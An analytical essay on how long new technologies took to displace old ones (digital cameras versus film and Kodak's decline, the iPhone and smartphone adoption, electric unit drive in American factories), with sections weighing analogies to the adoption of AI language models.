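Digital cameras made up about 25% of Japan's camera shipments in 2000 and 35% in 2001. Vinokurova and Kapoor write that they passed film cameras in 2002, and shipment trends support that date. If film camera shipments kept falling by 13% a year and digital camera shipments grew evenly between 2001 and 2003, Japanese makers shipped about 25 million digital cameras and 24 million film cameras in 2002. Ohkawa gives two dates, 2000 for sales and 2002 for production. The sales date presumably refers to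 revenue, since digital cameras cost more but were only a quarter of shipments in 2000.

It is harder to say when digital cameras had only a few percent of the market. Worldwide sales probably first passed a million a year before 1999, the date Vinokurova and Kapoor give. Hsu and Teng, in *PIDA*, report a Taiwanese industry association's estimates that 18.63 million digital cameras were sold worldwide in 2001, up 39% from 2000, and that sales in 2000 were up 136% from 1999. That implies 5.7 million in 1999. Sales in 1994 were probably a little over 80,000, nearly all of them Apple's. If sales grew at a constant rate from 1994 to 1999, they passed a million in about 1997, when a million was roughly 3% of all cameras sold. Digital cameras therefore took about five years, give or take a year or two, to go from 3% to half of the world market, and two years to go from a quarter to half.

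No single year was a clear turning point. The fastest recorded growth was 136% in 2000, when digital cameras were still a minority. Growth then slowed before picking up again. Sales rose by 53% to 72% a year from 2001 to reach 43.4 million in 2003, depending on which of the two figures for 2001 is used. This second acceleration is the closest thing to a tipping point in the data, though part of it may come from a change in which companies the association counted.

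Shipment figures also overstate how many people switched. Ohkawa writes that camera makers had sometimes kept their best models in production for decades, and that the electronics companies then forced everyone into much shorter product cycles. A family that bought a low-resolution camera in 1999, a better one in 2002 and a smaller one in 2006 accounts for three shipments.

### Which part was the last to be ready?

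Writers have attributed the timing of the rise in digital camera sales to resolution, price, memory, home computers and the internet. Dates can rule out some of these as the last constraint, because a factor that was in place long before sales rose cannot have been the last one needed.

Compression is the easiest explanation to rule out. The JPEG standard dates from 1992, and Japan proposed it for consumer digital cameras that same year, three years before the QV-10 and ten years before digital cameras passed film.

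Resolution alone fails the same test. Vinokurova and Kapoor report that the industrial camera Kodak built around its 1986 sensor made 4-by-6-inch prints about as sharp as those from film. At that size, the sensor's 1.4 million pixels come to about 240 per inch, compared with 113 for the picture from Apple's 1994 camera. But as late as the mid-1990s, a digital camera that could match film still cost thousands of dollars. The price of a given resolution then fell. Kodak's cheapest professional camera of 1991 cost $20,000 and had a little over one megapixel. In 2002 Kodak introduced one with 14 megapixels for $4,995, or $357 per megapixel. Resolution and price are therefore hardly separate explanations, because buyers needed a camera that was both sharp enough and cheap enough, and the year that happened was different for each buyer.

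Digital cameras began to sell in large numbers before their prints were sharp. Ohkawa dates the growth of the market from a 65,000-yen camera that could not match film in 1995. He describes the digital camera as a computer peripheral, which people bought when they were starting to send each other pictures electronically. This explanation fits the first years of growth better than print quality does. But home computers and the internet spread at the same time, and memory was also getting cheaper, so it is unclear which of these complements mattered most. To separate their effects, researchers would have to compare countries where cameras cost the same but the internet arrived at different times, or ask early buyers whether they already had a computer when they bought the camera.

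In 1997 Kodak introduced self-service kiosks in the United States, where customers could edit and print their pictures in a shop. According to the draft by Vinokurova and Kapoor, the kiosks were Kodak's only profitable combination of film and digital technology. They also made slow home printers less of an obstacle. But most people eventually stopped wanting prints of most of their pictures. Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's digital division, concedes in the comments under his MIT Sloan Management Review article that the industry had presumed people would print digital photos on photographic paper, and that this did not become the main use. A forecast based on when a digital camera could make a good small print would have given roughly the right date for mass sales, even though printing soon became unimportant.

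Sales of digital cameras rose before all the parts were ready. Vinokurova and Kapoor write that in the early 2000s the cameras were still expensive, drained their batteries quickly and made it difficult to view and download pictures. Tens of millions of people bought them anyway. Under the weakest-part rule, sales should have risen later, so buyers must have accepted a weakness in one part in exchange for an advantage elsewhere, such as not paying for film.

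### Why film looked healthy

In 1996 Kodak had a market value of more than $26 billion. Film sales did not begin to fall until 2001, a year before digital cameras began to outsell film cameras.

One reason is that film sales depend on how many film cameras people are using, and cameras last for years. Suppose that people keep a camera for ten years and that film cameras sold at a steady 32 million a year. At the end of 2000, when a quarter of new cameras were digital, about 93% of the cameras in use would still have needed film. Film sales therefore lagged behind the change in which cameras people were buying. George Eastman, Kodak's founder, had built the business on people buying film for cameras they already owned. He sold cameras cheaply because he expected each one to use at least twenty rolls.

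Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, offer a more general explanation. They distinguish how well a technology performs on its own from how well it performs in use, which also depends on its complements. The old technology has complements too, and improvements in any of them can prolong its life. How quickly the new technology replaces the old one therefore depends on whether the new technology's complements are ready and how much the old technology can still improve.

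| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology can still improve a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements of the new one are ready** | Fastest replacement | Long coexistence before replacement |
| **Complements of the new one are missing** | Very slow, then very fast | Slowest replacement |

In the lower left case, the old product keeps nearly all its customers only because the new one is late. The Mack Institute's *How to Build Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a summary for managers, calls this the "illusion of resilience". It calls the lower right case "robust resilience" and gives the example of bar codes, which radio tags have been slow to replace. The two cases are easy to confuse on a sales chart because the old product dominates for years in both. Adner and Kapoor expect the size of the market to stagnate under an illusion of resilience and to keep growing under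 robust resilience.

Adner and Kapoor tested the framework on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The machine's complements are a mask that carries the pattern and a light-sensitive coating called a resist. Ten new generations of machine came on the market between 1972 and 2009. Each could print finer detail than the generation it was meant to replace, and customers knew this and wanted it. Some took over almost immediately, but others took much longer, and three never succeeded. After interviewing 32 experts and reading the trade literature, Adner and Kapoor classified each case by how ready the complements were and how much the old technology could still improve. These classifications mostly matched how quickly each generation took over. This is a good test because customers' ignorance or reluctance can't explain the differences between the ten cases. But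 it covers one industry with a few expert buyers, and Adner and Kapoor classified the cases for a test of their own theory.

Kapoor later applied the framework to photography in a draft with Vinokurova. They describe the change from film as an illusion of resilience, because digital cameras sold late and film looked strong in the meantime. Film's fast collapse fits the framework, but its earlier growth does not. Under the framework, the film market should have stopped growing while digital cameras were delayed, yet Vinokurova and Kapoor report that it kept growing and stayed highly profitable. The framework also assumes that the new technology is already better on its own. Digital cameras in the 1990s were worse than film in resolution and price, so missing complements caused only part of the delay.

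The classification also may not have been possible in advance. To make it in 1995, Kodak would have had to know how much film could still improve. Film already recorded more detail than most families could see in their prints, so making it sharper would have won few customers, which supports putting film in the lower left of the table. But the Advanced Photo System was an attempt to improve film in other ways, with easier loading and a choice of picture formats. If it had sold well, film would have looked like a case of real resilience.

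### Kodak loses its advantage

Colour film protected Kodak from competition because hardly anyone else could make it. Shih writes in MIT Sloan Management Review that machines coated 60-inch-wide rolls of plastic with up to 24 layers of chemicals, in the dark, at 300 feet a minute. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had the skill and scale to compete seriously. Digital cameras needed none of this because they used modular parts, which a company could buy and combine without knowing how to make them. Hundreds of companies entered the market, many of them start-ups. Similarly, Sony's Trinitron was a leading television until flat screens and standard chips made televisions easy to design.

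Kodak had the largest share of the American digital camera market in 2004 and 2005, but its digital photography business had not broken even until 2003, Vinokurova and Kapoor report, because so many competitors had driven prices down. Industry figures for December 2004 also show pressure on prices. Manufacturers shipped about as many digital cameras as a year earlier, but CDRinfo reports that their total value fell by 2.2%, the first such drop since the yearly comparisons began in 2001.

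Film meanwhile cost more per roll to make as sales fell. It spoils with age, so Kodak couldn't make several years' supply at once and store it. Shih remembers when a whole year's sales of one type of film fell below the smallest batch the factory could produce. Dropping such films pushed professional photographers to digital cameras, and every lost sale spread the factory's costs over fewer rolls. Film for cinemas covered much of the cost until cinemas went digital too. Shops also lost interest. A film customer had come in three times, to buy the film, leave it for developing and collect the prints, and usually bought something else on each visit.

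Shih concludes that Kodak's managers foresaw film's decline but had no good options. Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on electronic imaging, disagreed in the comments under the article. In 1990 he was chief engineer of a system that made fantasy photographs for visitors to Disney's Epcot park. Its printing centre was at an air freight company in Ohio, so prints could reach any address in the mainland United States the next day. By 1993, he writes, it was fairly easy to predict when home users would be able to send pictures to such a centre. His team could have written the software, and a service for sharing pictures could have followed. But Kodak wanted digital products only where they were not "potentially parasitic to film".

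Unlike Shih, Waybright was at Kodak in the years before 1997. Some of the evidence also supports Waybright. Shih mentions that Kodak's film division later bought a start-up and gave it exclusive rights to online photo printing, which conflicted with his own division's goals. But from the early 1980s Kodak spent a third of its research budget on digital technology. Both men can be right if Kodak paid for the research and held back the products that would have hurt film. Waybright's claim that the timing was easy to predict is weaker, because he made it with hindsight and Kodak's chief executive, George Fisher, got the timing wrong in the same years.

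It is also uncertain how much an early start would have helped. In the mid-1990s, Fisher and his finance chief tried to sell the whole company. They talked to Xerox, Intel, Adobe, Hewlett-Packard and others but found no buyer. In 2007 Kodak entered the inkjet business, selling printers for about $50 more than its competitors did and ink for half the price. The new business needed money while Kodak was paying to close its film factories, and the company filed for bankruptcy in January 2012.

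### The phone absorbs the camera

Craig McGowan, a product manager in Shih's division, agrees with Shih's account but says the worst problems came from a second change, when photography stopped being a separate business and became part of other products. Cameras went into phones and photo sharing moved to social networks, and Kodak had no particular strength in either.

The shipment data make this an unlikely main cause of the bankruptcy. Kodak filed only a year after digital camera shipments peaked, and manufacturers still shipped more than 115 million in 2011, according to Statista's *CIPA companies' shipments of digital still cameras worldwide from 1999 to 2023*. This timing supports Shih's explanation that anyone could make the cameras but few could profit from them.

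Phones later destroyed that market. Their owners had already paid for most of the parts that held back the early digital camera. A phone already has a screen, a battery, memory and a processor, so its manufacturer needs to add only a lens and a sensor. Phones were also connected to a network, while cameras usually were not. Ohkawa noted in 2008 that the technology and file formats of digital cameras had already moved into phones. The camera industry had developed parts for another industry's product, as had the bicycle plants that turned to cars.

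The effect varied greatly by type of camera. Shipments of cameras with a built-in lens, the type most families owned, fell 98%, from almost 109 million in 2010 to 1.7 million in 2023, according to Statista's *Camera Industry*. Shipments of cameras with interchangeable lenses fell only by about half, from some 12.5 million to 6 million, because their buyers wanted something a phone could not offer. Within this group, mirrorless cameras, a newer design without the mirror of the traditional reflex camera, were still gaining. PetaPixel's *Digital Camera Shipments Increased Last Year for the First Time Since 2017* (2025) calls 2024 their best year yet.

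People began to prefer phone cameras to dedicated cameras before the phones took better pictures. Statista's *Digital Photography* describes how manufacturers first competed on megapixels and only later worked on depth and low light, where phones had been most obviously worse. For most people it was enough that the phone was in their pocket and could send the picture. Birkinshaw (2023), in *How incumbent firms respond to emerging technologies*, distinguishes two effects of digital technology. Image sensors first made film obsolete, and a few years later people changed what they did with pictures, by sharing them on services such as Instagram. He finds that the second type of change is faster and less predictable. A Kodak planner who predicted in 1978 that digital cameras would replace film in the 2000s would have been right for about ten years, until phones replaced most of those cameras.

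### The camera as a model for AI

In June 2024, Ethan Mollick used the digital camera to explain language models in One Useful Thing, writing that their progress "isn't a steady curve but a series of thresholds". His article's chart of camera sales was an example. He had asked an AI model to extract the figures from an old PDF, a task GPT-4 had got wrong earlier that year. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost no mistakes, and he decided to use AI for such work from then on.

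The camera data support the general idea. Sensors improved for two decades with almost no effect on sales, and then digital cameras went from about 3% of the market to half in roughly five years. Mollick's "couple of years" is right for the rise from a quarter of sales to half, but too short for the whole rise.

They are much weaker evidence for his claim that one threshold, the resolution of a Polaroid, was responsible. Growth was fast before and after the cameras became good enough for prints, and several complements improved in the same years. Thresholds also differ between users, so one AI user could experience a sudden change, as Mollick did with his PDF, while total use grew more smoothly.

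He also expects the changes to be irrevocable. In photography, the switch to digital pictures has been permanent, but digital camera sales have fallen 92% since 2010.

Mollick adds that it is harder to tell when an AI model has passed a threshold than when a camera has, because AI has no equivalent of a pixel count and users have to go by experience. His own test was a passage from *Hamlet* that hints at an obscene name for a flower, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet understood what he was asking. But it was also hard to tell how good a digital camera had to be. People at Kodak knew the pixel count exactly and still gave estimates that differed by a factor of nine for how many pixels would replace film, and phones later displaced cameras even though they took worse pictures. Mollick suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI almost manages and trying them again with every new model.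 Such a list would record when a task becomes possible for the person who keeps it, but not when other people start to use AI for it.

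## The smartphone

Smartphones, handheld computers that also make phone calls, were on sale for years without much success before they displaced the digital camera. IBM's Simon, usually counted as the first, reached American shops in August 1994, almost thirteen years before Apple's iPhone. It had a touchscreen and could send email and faxes. BellSouth, the telephone company that sold it, stopped after about six months and 50,000 sales.

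### What the early smartphones lacked

Nearly every part of the Simon was inadequate. It weighed 510 grams, its nickel-cadmium battery lasted for about an hour of calls, and its modem sent 2,400 bits a second, so a 300-kilobyte web page would have taken 17 minutes to load. The Nokia 9000 Communicator of 1996, which opened like a small laptop, weighed 397 grams and had a black-and white screen. It sent data about four times as fast, so the same page would have loaded in about four minutes.

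The next phones were good enough for particular groups. *Effects of Components on Ecosystem Value* (Jamison and Wang, 2021) describes the BlackBerry 5810 of 2002 as popular with business users, who wanted email enough to put up with plugging in a headset to make a call. Palm's pocket organisers had sold well since 1996 but could not make calls. The Treo 600 combined an organiser, email and a phone in 2003. Like the press photographers who bought electronic cameras in the 1980s, these customers had one urgent need and could ignore the product's faults.

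None of these phones was much good for the web. The web-design site LukeW describes a test of the Motorola Z3, an up-to-date American phone in 2006. The user started the browser and almost two minutes later saw a page of a few text links. The user then had to type on a number pad, pressing a key up to three times for each letter.

### Old parts in a new phone

Apple put the iPhone on sale on 29 June 2007. Its main parts had been developed separately, and most had already earned money in other products.

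| Part | Origin | Customers before 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitive touchscreen | A British radar laboratory, 1965; versions that could follow several fingers, 1980s | Makers of laptop touchpads, which use the same principle |
| Lithium-ion battery | Sony, on sale from 1991 | Makers of camcorders, laptops and phones |
| Flash memory | Toshiba, 1980s | Makers of digital cameras and music players |
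| Low-power ARM processor | Acorn, a British home-computer maker, 1985 | Makers of phones and organisers |
| Mobile data network | Digital phone networks, 1990s; third-generation (3G) networks, Japan, 2001 | Business users, mostly for email |

The touchscreen was the least familiar of these to phone buyers. The Simon's screen had two layers that touched when the user pressed on them, usually with a stylus, and it could register only one point at a time. A capacitive screen contains a grid of transparent electrodes. A finger conducts electricity, so it disturbs the electric field nearby, and a chip that scans the whole grid can locate several fingers at once. The user can therefore resize a web page by pinching or spreading two fingers, which made it much easier to read pages designed for desktop computers on a 3.5-inch screen.

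Other manufacturers could buy such parts too, and some had used them before Apple did. Invention & Technology's *Killer Apps* (2009) lists a 2000 Samsung phone with a built-in music player, a 2002 Treo that let owners install small programs, and the LG Prada, which had a touchscreen earlier in 2007. It credits Apple with combining these features in one simple interface.

The smartphone suggests that combining the parts can itself be the last problem to be solved. Anyone can say in hindsight that a failed product lacked "integration", so this claim needs independent evidence. LG's phone provides some, because it had a comparable screen in the same year but did not have a comparable effect. *Summarizing the iPhone transformation* (West, 2010) also observes that competitors managed to copy Apple's hardware but not its skill in designing whole systems. Makers of digital cameras had not needed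 that skill.

This makes forecasting harder. In 2005 someone could have plotted battery capacity, memory prices and network speeds and found them all close to good enough, but could not have predicted from those trends when a company would combine the technologies well. Nokia had far more experience with phones than Apple did and had been selling smartphones for a decade.

### The web came first, the app store later

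West and Michael Mace, a consultant who had worked for both Apple and Palm, argue in *Browsing as the killer app* that the iPhone succeeded because Apple treated the mobile internet as another way to reach the existing internet. Phone companies had spent a decade trying to build a separate mobile internet with its own services. iPhone users soon showed more interest in browsing than users of any other phone in the United States or Europe.

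The web also spared Apple a problem that new platforms usually have. Customers don't buy a device without programs, but developers don't write any until enough people own the device. Pacific Standard's *Why the iPhone Won* quotes West and Mace's estimate of 1 trillion web pages, all of which existed before Apple sold its first phone. The iPhone's most important complement was therefore ready at launch, and Apple had not paid for it.

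Several other complements were not ready, or the phone could not use them. A month before the launch, Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said the carrier Cingular (later AT&T) was spending a fortune on 3G networks but "so far there ain't a lot to do with them". He promised to take advantage of that investment. But the first iPhone had no 3G radio, so away from Wi-Fi it used an older, slower network.

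The iPhone also launched without an app store. Apple initially told outside developers to write web pages that behaved like programs. The App Store opened in July 2008, along with the iPhone 3G, and grew from a few hundred programs to 10,000 by early December. In January 2009 Apple announced 500 million downloads. Grigsby (2009), in *iPhone App Store*, calls it the surprise of 2008 and recalls that its success had not seemed obvious at the start of that year. A forecaster listing the complements of a successful smartphone in 2007 might easily have left out the app store, the one people now associate with it most.

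One complement to the iPhone was the data plan that AT&T required every iPhone customer to buy, which cost $30 a month by 2010. Pacific Standard argues that this encouraged casual browsing, because people who had already paid for data did not have to keep track of their time online. The plan also made the phone expensive to own. Together with the cheapest package of calls and texts, it brought the bill to $75 a month, or $1,800 over the two-year contract, several times the price of the phone itself.

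### How fast smartphones spread

Apple sold 4 million iPhones in the first six and a half months and 6.1 million in total before replacing the original model in July 2008. Its successor, the iPhone 3G, sold a million in its first weekend. By April 2010 Apple had sold 50 million iPhones of all models. Average sales rose from about half a million a month before July 2008 to about two million a month afterwards.

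Worldwide smartphone sales rose from 120 million in 2007 to 1.5 billion in 2016, an average increase of 32% a year, according to figures in Jamison and Wang. Their paper gives both numbers in dollars, but they must be numbers of phones, since Apple's first 4 million iPhones alone brought in more than a billion dollars. About 1.3 billion phones of all kinds were sold each year around 2007, so smartphones started with roughly 9% of the market. At a constant growth rate, they would have reached half of that 1.3 billion in about 2013, a slightly slower rise than the digital camera's. By 2016, annual smartphone sales were higher than sales of all phones had been in 2007.

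The 1.3 billion figure comes from a forecast that people still quote as a famous mistake. At the end of April 2007, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, told *USA Today* in an on-stage interview that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting any significant market share. Gruber (2007), a technology blogger, published the longer passage at the time, in which Ballmer said Apple might get 2% or 3% of all phones and that he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60% to 80% of them.

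Two or three percent of 1.3 billion is 26 to 39 million phones a year. Apple took almost three years to sell its first 50 million, so Ballmer's figure was if anything too high for that period. By 2016 it was far too low, as Apple's system ran on 15% of the smartphones sold that year, or about 225 million. His preference for supplying software to many manufacturers was also sound, but Google succeeded with it instead of Microsoft. Google's Android ran on nearly all the other smartphones sold in 2016, while Microsoft's system had almost disappeared.

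The research firm Forrester made a better forecast a month after the launch, when it said the iPhone was the beginning of the end for the stripped-down mobile web (quoted in Fortt, 2007, *Forrester*). Forrester had tested the phone and judged what it could do, whereas Ballmer had reasoned from its price before it was on sale. Forrester also had an easier task, because it did not have to predict how many people would buy one.

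### Did the phone or its complements set the date?

iPhone sales accelerated in July 2008, when the App Store opened and the phone gained 3G. This looks like strong evidence that the complements had been holding it back. But two other things changed in the same month. The upfront price in the United States fell from $399 to $199 with a contract, and Apple went from selling in a handful of countries to more than twenty. The sales figures cannot separate these causes.

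Comparing different phones gives some evidence against the app store as an explanation for the iPhone's adoption. In December 2008 West compared the number of programs available for each system with its estimated share of smartphone sales. Palm had 29,000 programs and about 2% of the market, Windows had 18,000 and 12%, and the iPhone had 10,000 and 17%. He concluded that a system may need a certain number of programs, but that more are not better beyond that point. West acknowledges that the comparison is rough, because older systems had had longer to accumulate programs and the launch of a new model inflated Apple's share that quarter. The comparison also doesn't measure how easy the store made it to find, buy and install programs, which may have been its real contribution. Jamison and Wang cite Garcia-Swartz and Garcia-Vicente (2015), who found that iPhone shipments and new apps rose together,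 as one would expect if each encouraged the other.

In Jamison and Wang's account, smartphones drove the adoption of 3G more than the reverse. They used data on 34 countries from 2003 to 2017 to test whether 3G subscriptions grew faster after the iPhone arrived. They treated the iPhone and its Android imitators as one innovation because they could not separate the two statistically. Subscriptions grew by about 4.5 per 100 people a year without the new phones and by 6 more with them, so the phones accounted for nearly 60% of the total growth.

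Jamison and Wang don't claim to have shown causation. The iPhone reached most countries between 2008 and 2010, so anything else that changed worldwide in those years could produce the same pattern. The definition of a subscription did change. Countries had been counting everyone who could use mobile broadband and switched to counting only those who did, so Jamison and Wang had to estimate the earlier numbers. Using a different ratio for each region gave similar results. But when they allowed for each country's subscriptions in the previous year, the effect disappeared in the rich countries of the OECD and remained only in other countries.

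Japan had 3G six years before the iPhone, Cingular had a network with little to do on it, and the web was already enormous. For several years no phone made good use of these, so the iPhone probably determined when smartphone adoption began to rise. How far it rose depended on other companies. In early 2010, Pacific Standard reports, Nokia still had 39.3% of the smartphone market, BlackBerry's maker 19.4% and Apple 16.1%. The first successful Android phone had appeared only in October 2009, yet Android phones outnumbered iPhones by 2010 and Android was the leading system by early 2011. Google let any manufacturer use Android, and some made cheap phones for people who would never have paid Apple's prices.

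### The "iPhone moment" of AI

In March 2023 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told its developer conference that a new computing platform had been invented. "The iPhone moment of AI has started," he said, as quoted by BigDATAwire (2023). He was talking about ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, which was four months old and already had over 100 million users, according to NVIDIA's *GTC Keynote Wrap-Up*. He added that generative AI had created "a sense of urgency" for companies to rethink their products.

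Comparing ChatGPT to the iPhone is reasonable as far as their component technologies go. BigDATAwire describes ChatGPT as the latest in a long line of advances that ran on Nvidia's graphics processors. In both cases, much of the technology existed before most people noticed it, and they noticed when a company made it easy to use.

The comparison is less helpful about timing, because the iPhone itself caught on slowly. The phone of June 2007 was expensive and sold in few countries, and it lacked the app store and the faster network connection that later made it so useful. There is no good reason to expect AI to follow the same schedule. Counted from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, that schedule would have cheaper imitations outnumbering the original after about three years and the new technology reaching half its market in about 2028. ChatGPT gained users much faster than the iPhone because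 they could open it on computers and phones they already owned. That also makes its user numbers a poor measure of how far it had progressed, since trying a free website commits a person to much less than a two-year phone contract does.

The phrase also implies that people can recognise such a moment while it is happening. The Simon, the Communicator and the BlackBerry each combined a phone with a computer, and someone could have announced the arrival of the pocket computer when any of them came out. Even in 2010 the iPhone was only third in its market. The companies whose systems dominated smartphones in 2007 had almost vanished from the market by 2016, so an early lead like ChatGPT's in 2023 is weak evidence that a product will last.

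Huang also had something to sell. In the same speech he announced new processors for running language models and a service that rents out Nvidia's computers, and a company that feels it must hurry is a likely customer for both. He had used grand language before, calling the growth of deep learning a "Cambrian explosion" in 2017. None of this makes him wrong, and a supplier sees orders before the public sees products. But a supplier can do well without knowing which product will win, as a maker of flash memory could in 2007 by selling to both Apple and its imitators. Huang also didn't say how many people would use AI by a given year, or for what. Ballmer's prediction was wrong, but it included a percentage that can be checked against what happened.

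## Electric motors in factories

By 1890 an American factory owner could buy a reliable electric motor and the equipment to generate current for it. But in 1900 steam engines still provided about 80% of the power that drove factory machines, and electric motors less than 5%. The motors' share didn't reach half until around 1919, and factories then became much more productive within a decade. Thousands of factory owners had to combine motors with their own machinery, often in a new building, whereas one company could combine the parts of a smartphone for everyone.

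### One engine, hundreds of machines

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how a steam-driven factory worked. A single engine turned metal line shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts connected the countershafts to the machines. An operator could stop one machine by pulling a lever that disconnected it, but the shafts kept turning from morning until night, even when few machines were in use. Turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

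Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work. The belts blocked the light and left no room for overhead cranes in most of the building. Fire could spread through the holes where belts ran between floors, and one broken shaft could stop a room of machines or the entire factory.

The first owners to use electricity replaced the engine with a large motor and left the rest of the machinery alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill benefited because it could use power from a dam upriver. A large factory with its own steam engine gained much less. Big steam engines were fairly efficient, and electricity in large quantities was expensive or unavailable, so in 1891 steam was still the cheaper way to run a large plant.

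In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, in which each motor turned a short line shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting, about 120 feet each. A department could work overtime without turning the shafts in the rest of the plant. Group drive typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

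### A motor on every machine

Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, removed the shafts. It looked like a poor investment to anyone comparing only the cost of power. Machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once, so they could share a fairly small motor. Separate motors each had to meet their own machine's maximum demand, so their combined capacity was often five to seven times that of a shared motor.

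The benefits came from the new layout. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less, and install overhead cranes for heavy pieces. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without enlarging its building. Machines ran at steadier speeds, and a broken motor stopped only one machine.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on electric driving. Output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power. The reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, and disappointed owners had less reason to speak. But even half the reported gain would have been worth far more than the coal.

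### Why it took forty years

The best-known account of the delay is *The Dynamo and the Computer* by David (1990). David reports that electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. He dates the first central power stations to 1881, so reaching 50% took almost forty years from then. The table combines Devine's figures for the electric share with productivity data that Devine reprints, rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

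| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Factories adopted electric motors steadily, with no tipping point. The electric share of factory power rose by 20 to 28 percentage points in each decade, and took about four times as long to reach half as the digital camera's share did. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity until motors already provided half the power. Productivity then rose suddenly. Between 1919 and 1929, American factories increased their output by 64% while the hours worked fell by 5%.

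In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos. He attributed the delay largely to the cost of replacing factories that still worked. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes David's second reason, that people had to work out the details for many kinds of factory in many places. This work gradually trained architects and engineers to build the new type.

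A hypothetical example shows how owners could be right to wait. Suppose an old factory spends $60 on labour and $30 on materials and other running costs for each unit it makes. An electric factory spends only $46 on labour, because each worker makes 30% more, but a new building and machines of either type cost $18 per unit.

| Cost per unit | Keep the old factory | Build a new steam factory | Build a new electric factory |
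|---|---|---|---|
| At the original wage | $90 | $108 | $94 |
| After wages rise by half | $120 | $138 | $117 |

At the original wage, anyone building a new factory chooses electricity, but owners of old factories keep them because the buildings are already paid for and only their running costs matter. If owners electrify only when a factory wears out, and factories last forty years, half of the old ones will still be standing after twenty. But when wages rise by half, it becomes worthwhile to replace an old factory with an electric one, even though the motor hasn't changed.

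Wages did rise by about that much. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. More than a million Europeans a year had been arriving in the United States before the war, and then new laws, stopped mass immigration. David and Wright now considered this change in the labour market alongside electrification, describing the 1920s as the meeting of two largely independent developments, helped by a good climate for investment.

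Factory output relative to the combined input of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, since a few inventions in particular industries would have produced a more uneven pattern.

### Were the parts really ready?

The electric motor was ready long before the 1920s, but some of the other technology factories needed was not. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and pulleys. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models to individual motors, yet a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current motors, but engineers had no practical way to vary their speed. This mattered less as factories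 bought specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds.

The electricity supply was also still improving. In 1909, factories generated their own current for 64% of their motor capacity. Steam turbines and larger networks then made power companies much cheaper suppliers, and by 1919 these companies powered 57% of factory motor capacity. According to David and Wright, electrification sped up markedly only after 1914–1917, when the real price of purchased power fell substantially.

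The lack of cheap electricity may therefore have been the main obstacle. Productivity surged within a few years after cheap power arrived, which broadly fits the weakest-part model. But Devine's evidence suggests this is not the full explanation. Crocker was already reporting large gains in 1901, when most electrified factories made their own power. In 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes, and a factory in Maine used line shafts until 1962. Cheap power probably explains much of the timing, and old buildings explain why many owners took so long to use it well.

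British evidence supports the link between electricity and productivity, though the effect was weaker than in the United States. David and Wright report that British manufacturing productivity grew by 0.6% a year before the First World War and 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, and that economic historians of Britain rank electrification among the main causes. They suggest that American employers benefited from high school graduates who could learn new routines easily, while British training declined.

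Ristuccia and Solomou are much more sceptical in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* A general purpose technology is one with uses across most of the economy, and electricity is one of the few examples economists agree on. Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use per factory worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity as electricity use increased. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, the link between electricity use and productivity was moderate at best and weak by many measures.

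Their result does not rule out David's explanation, because electricity per worker doesn't measure how factories used the electricity. A mill that turned its old shafts with one large motor could use plenty of electricity and gain little in productivity. But this also makes David's explanation harder to use for forecasting, because we can't tell from growth in a country's electricity use how far its factories have reorganised or when productivity will rise.

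### The complement with no trend line

The last complement was the reorganisation of factories, which required new buildings, new skills and different management. A forecaster could have plotted the price of a kilowatt-hour or a motor, but there was no comparable measure of how well factory owners understood the new layout or how soon they would be willing to pay for it, and progress was not steady from year to year. In the worked example, this is like knowing that part C must reach its required level without being able to measure it.

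Lack of imagination may have contributed to the delay. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that owners may have struggled to imagine how everything would have to adapt to electricity. Engineers, however, debated unit drive from 1895, and by 1904 most observers expected it to replace the alternatives for nearly all large tools. Spreading that knowledge to owners took longer and cost money. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and provided free engineering work, because the productivity gains did not come automatically.

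Such work can distort the statistics, in a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. Suppose 100 workers make 1,000 units a year, and ten of them spend a year designing a new way to work. Output falls to 900 with the same number of workers, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The new process is valuable to the firm, but official statistics don't count it as output. If the 100 workers then make 1,200 units a year, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. Part of that rise is the return on the design work, which was never recorded as an investment.

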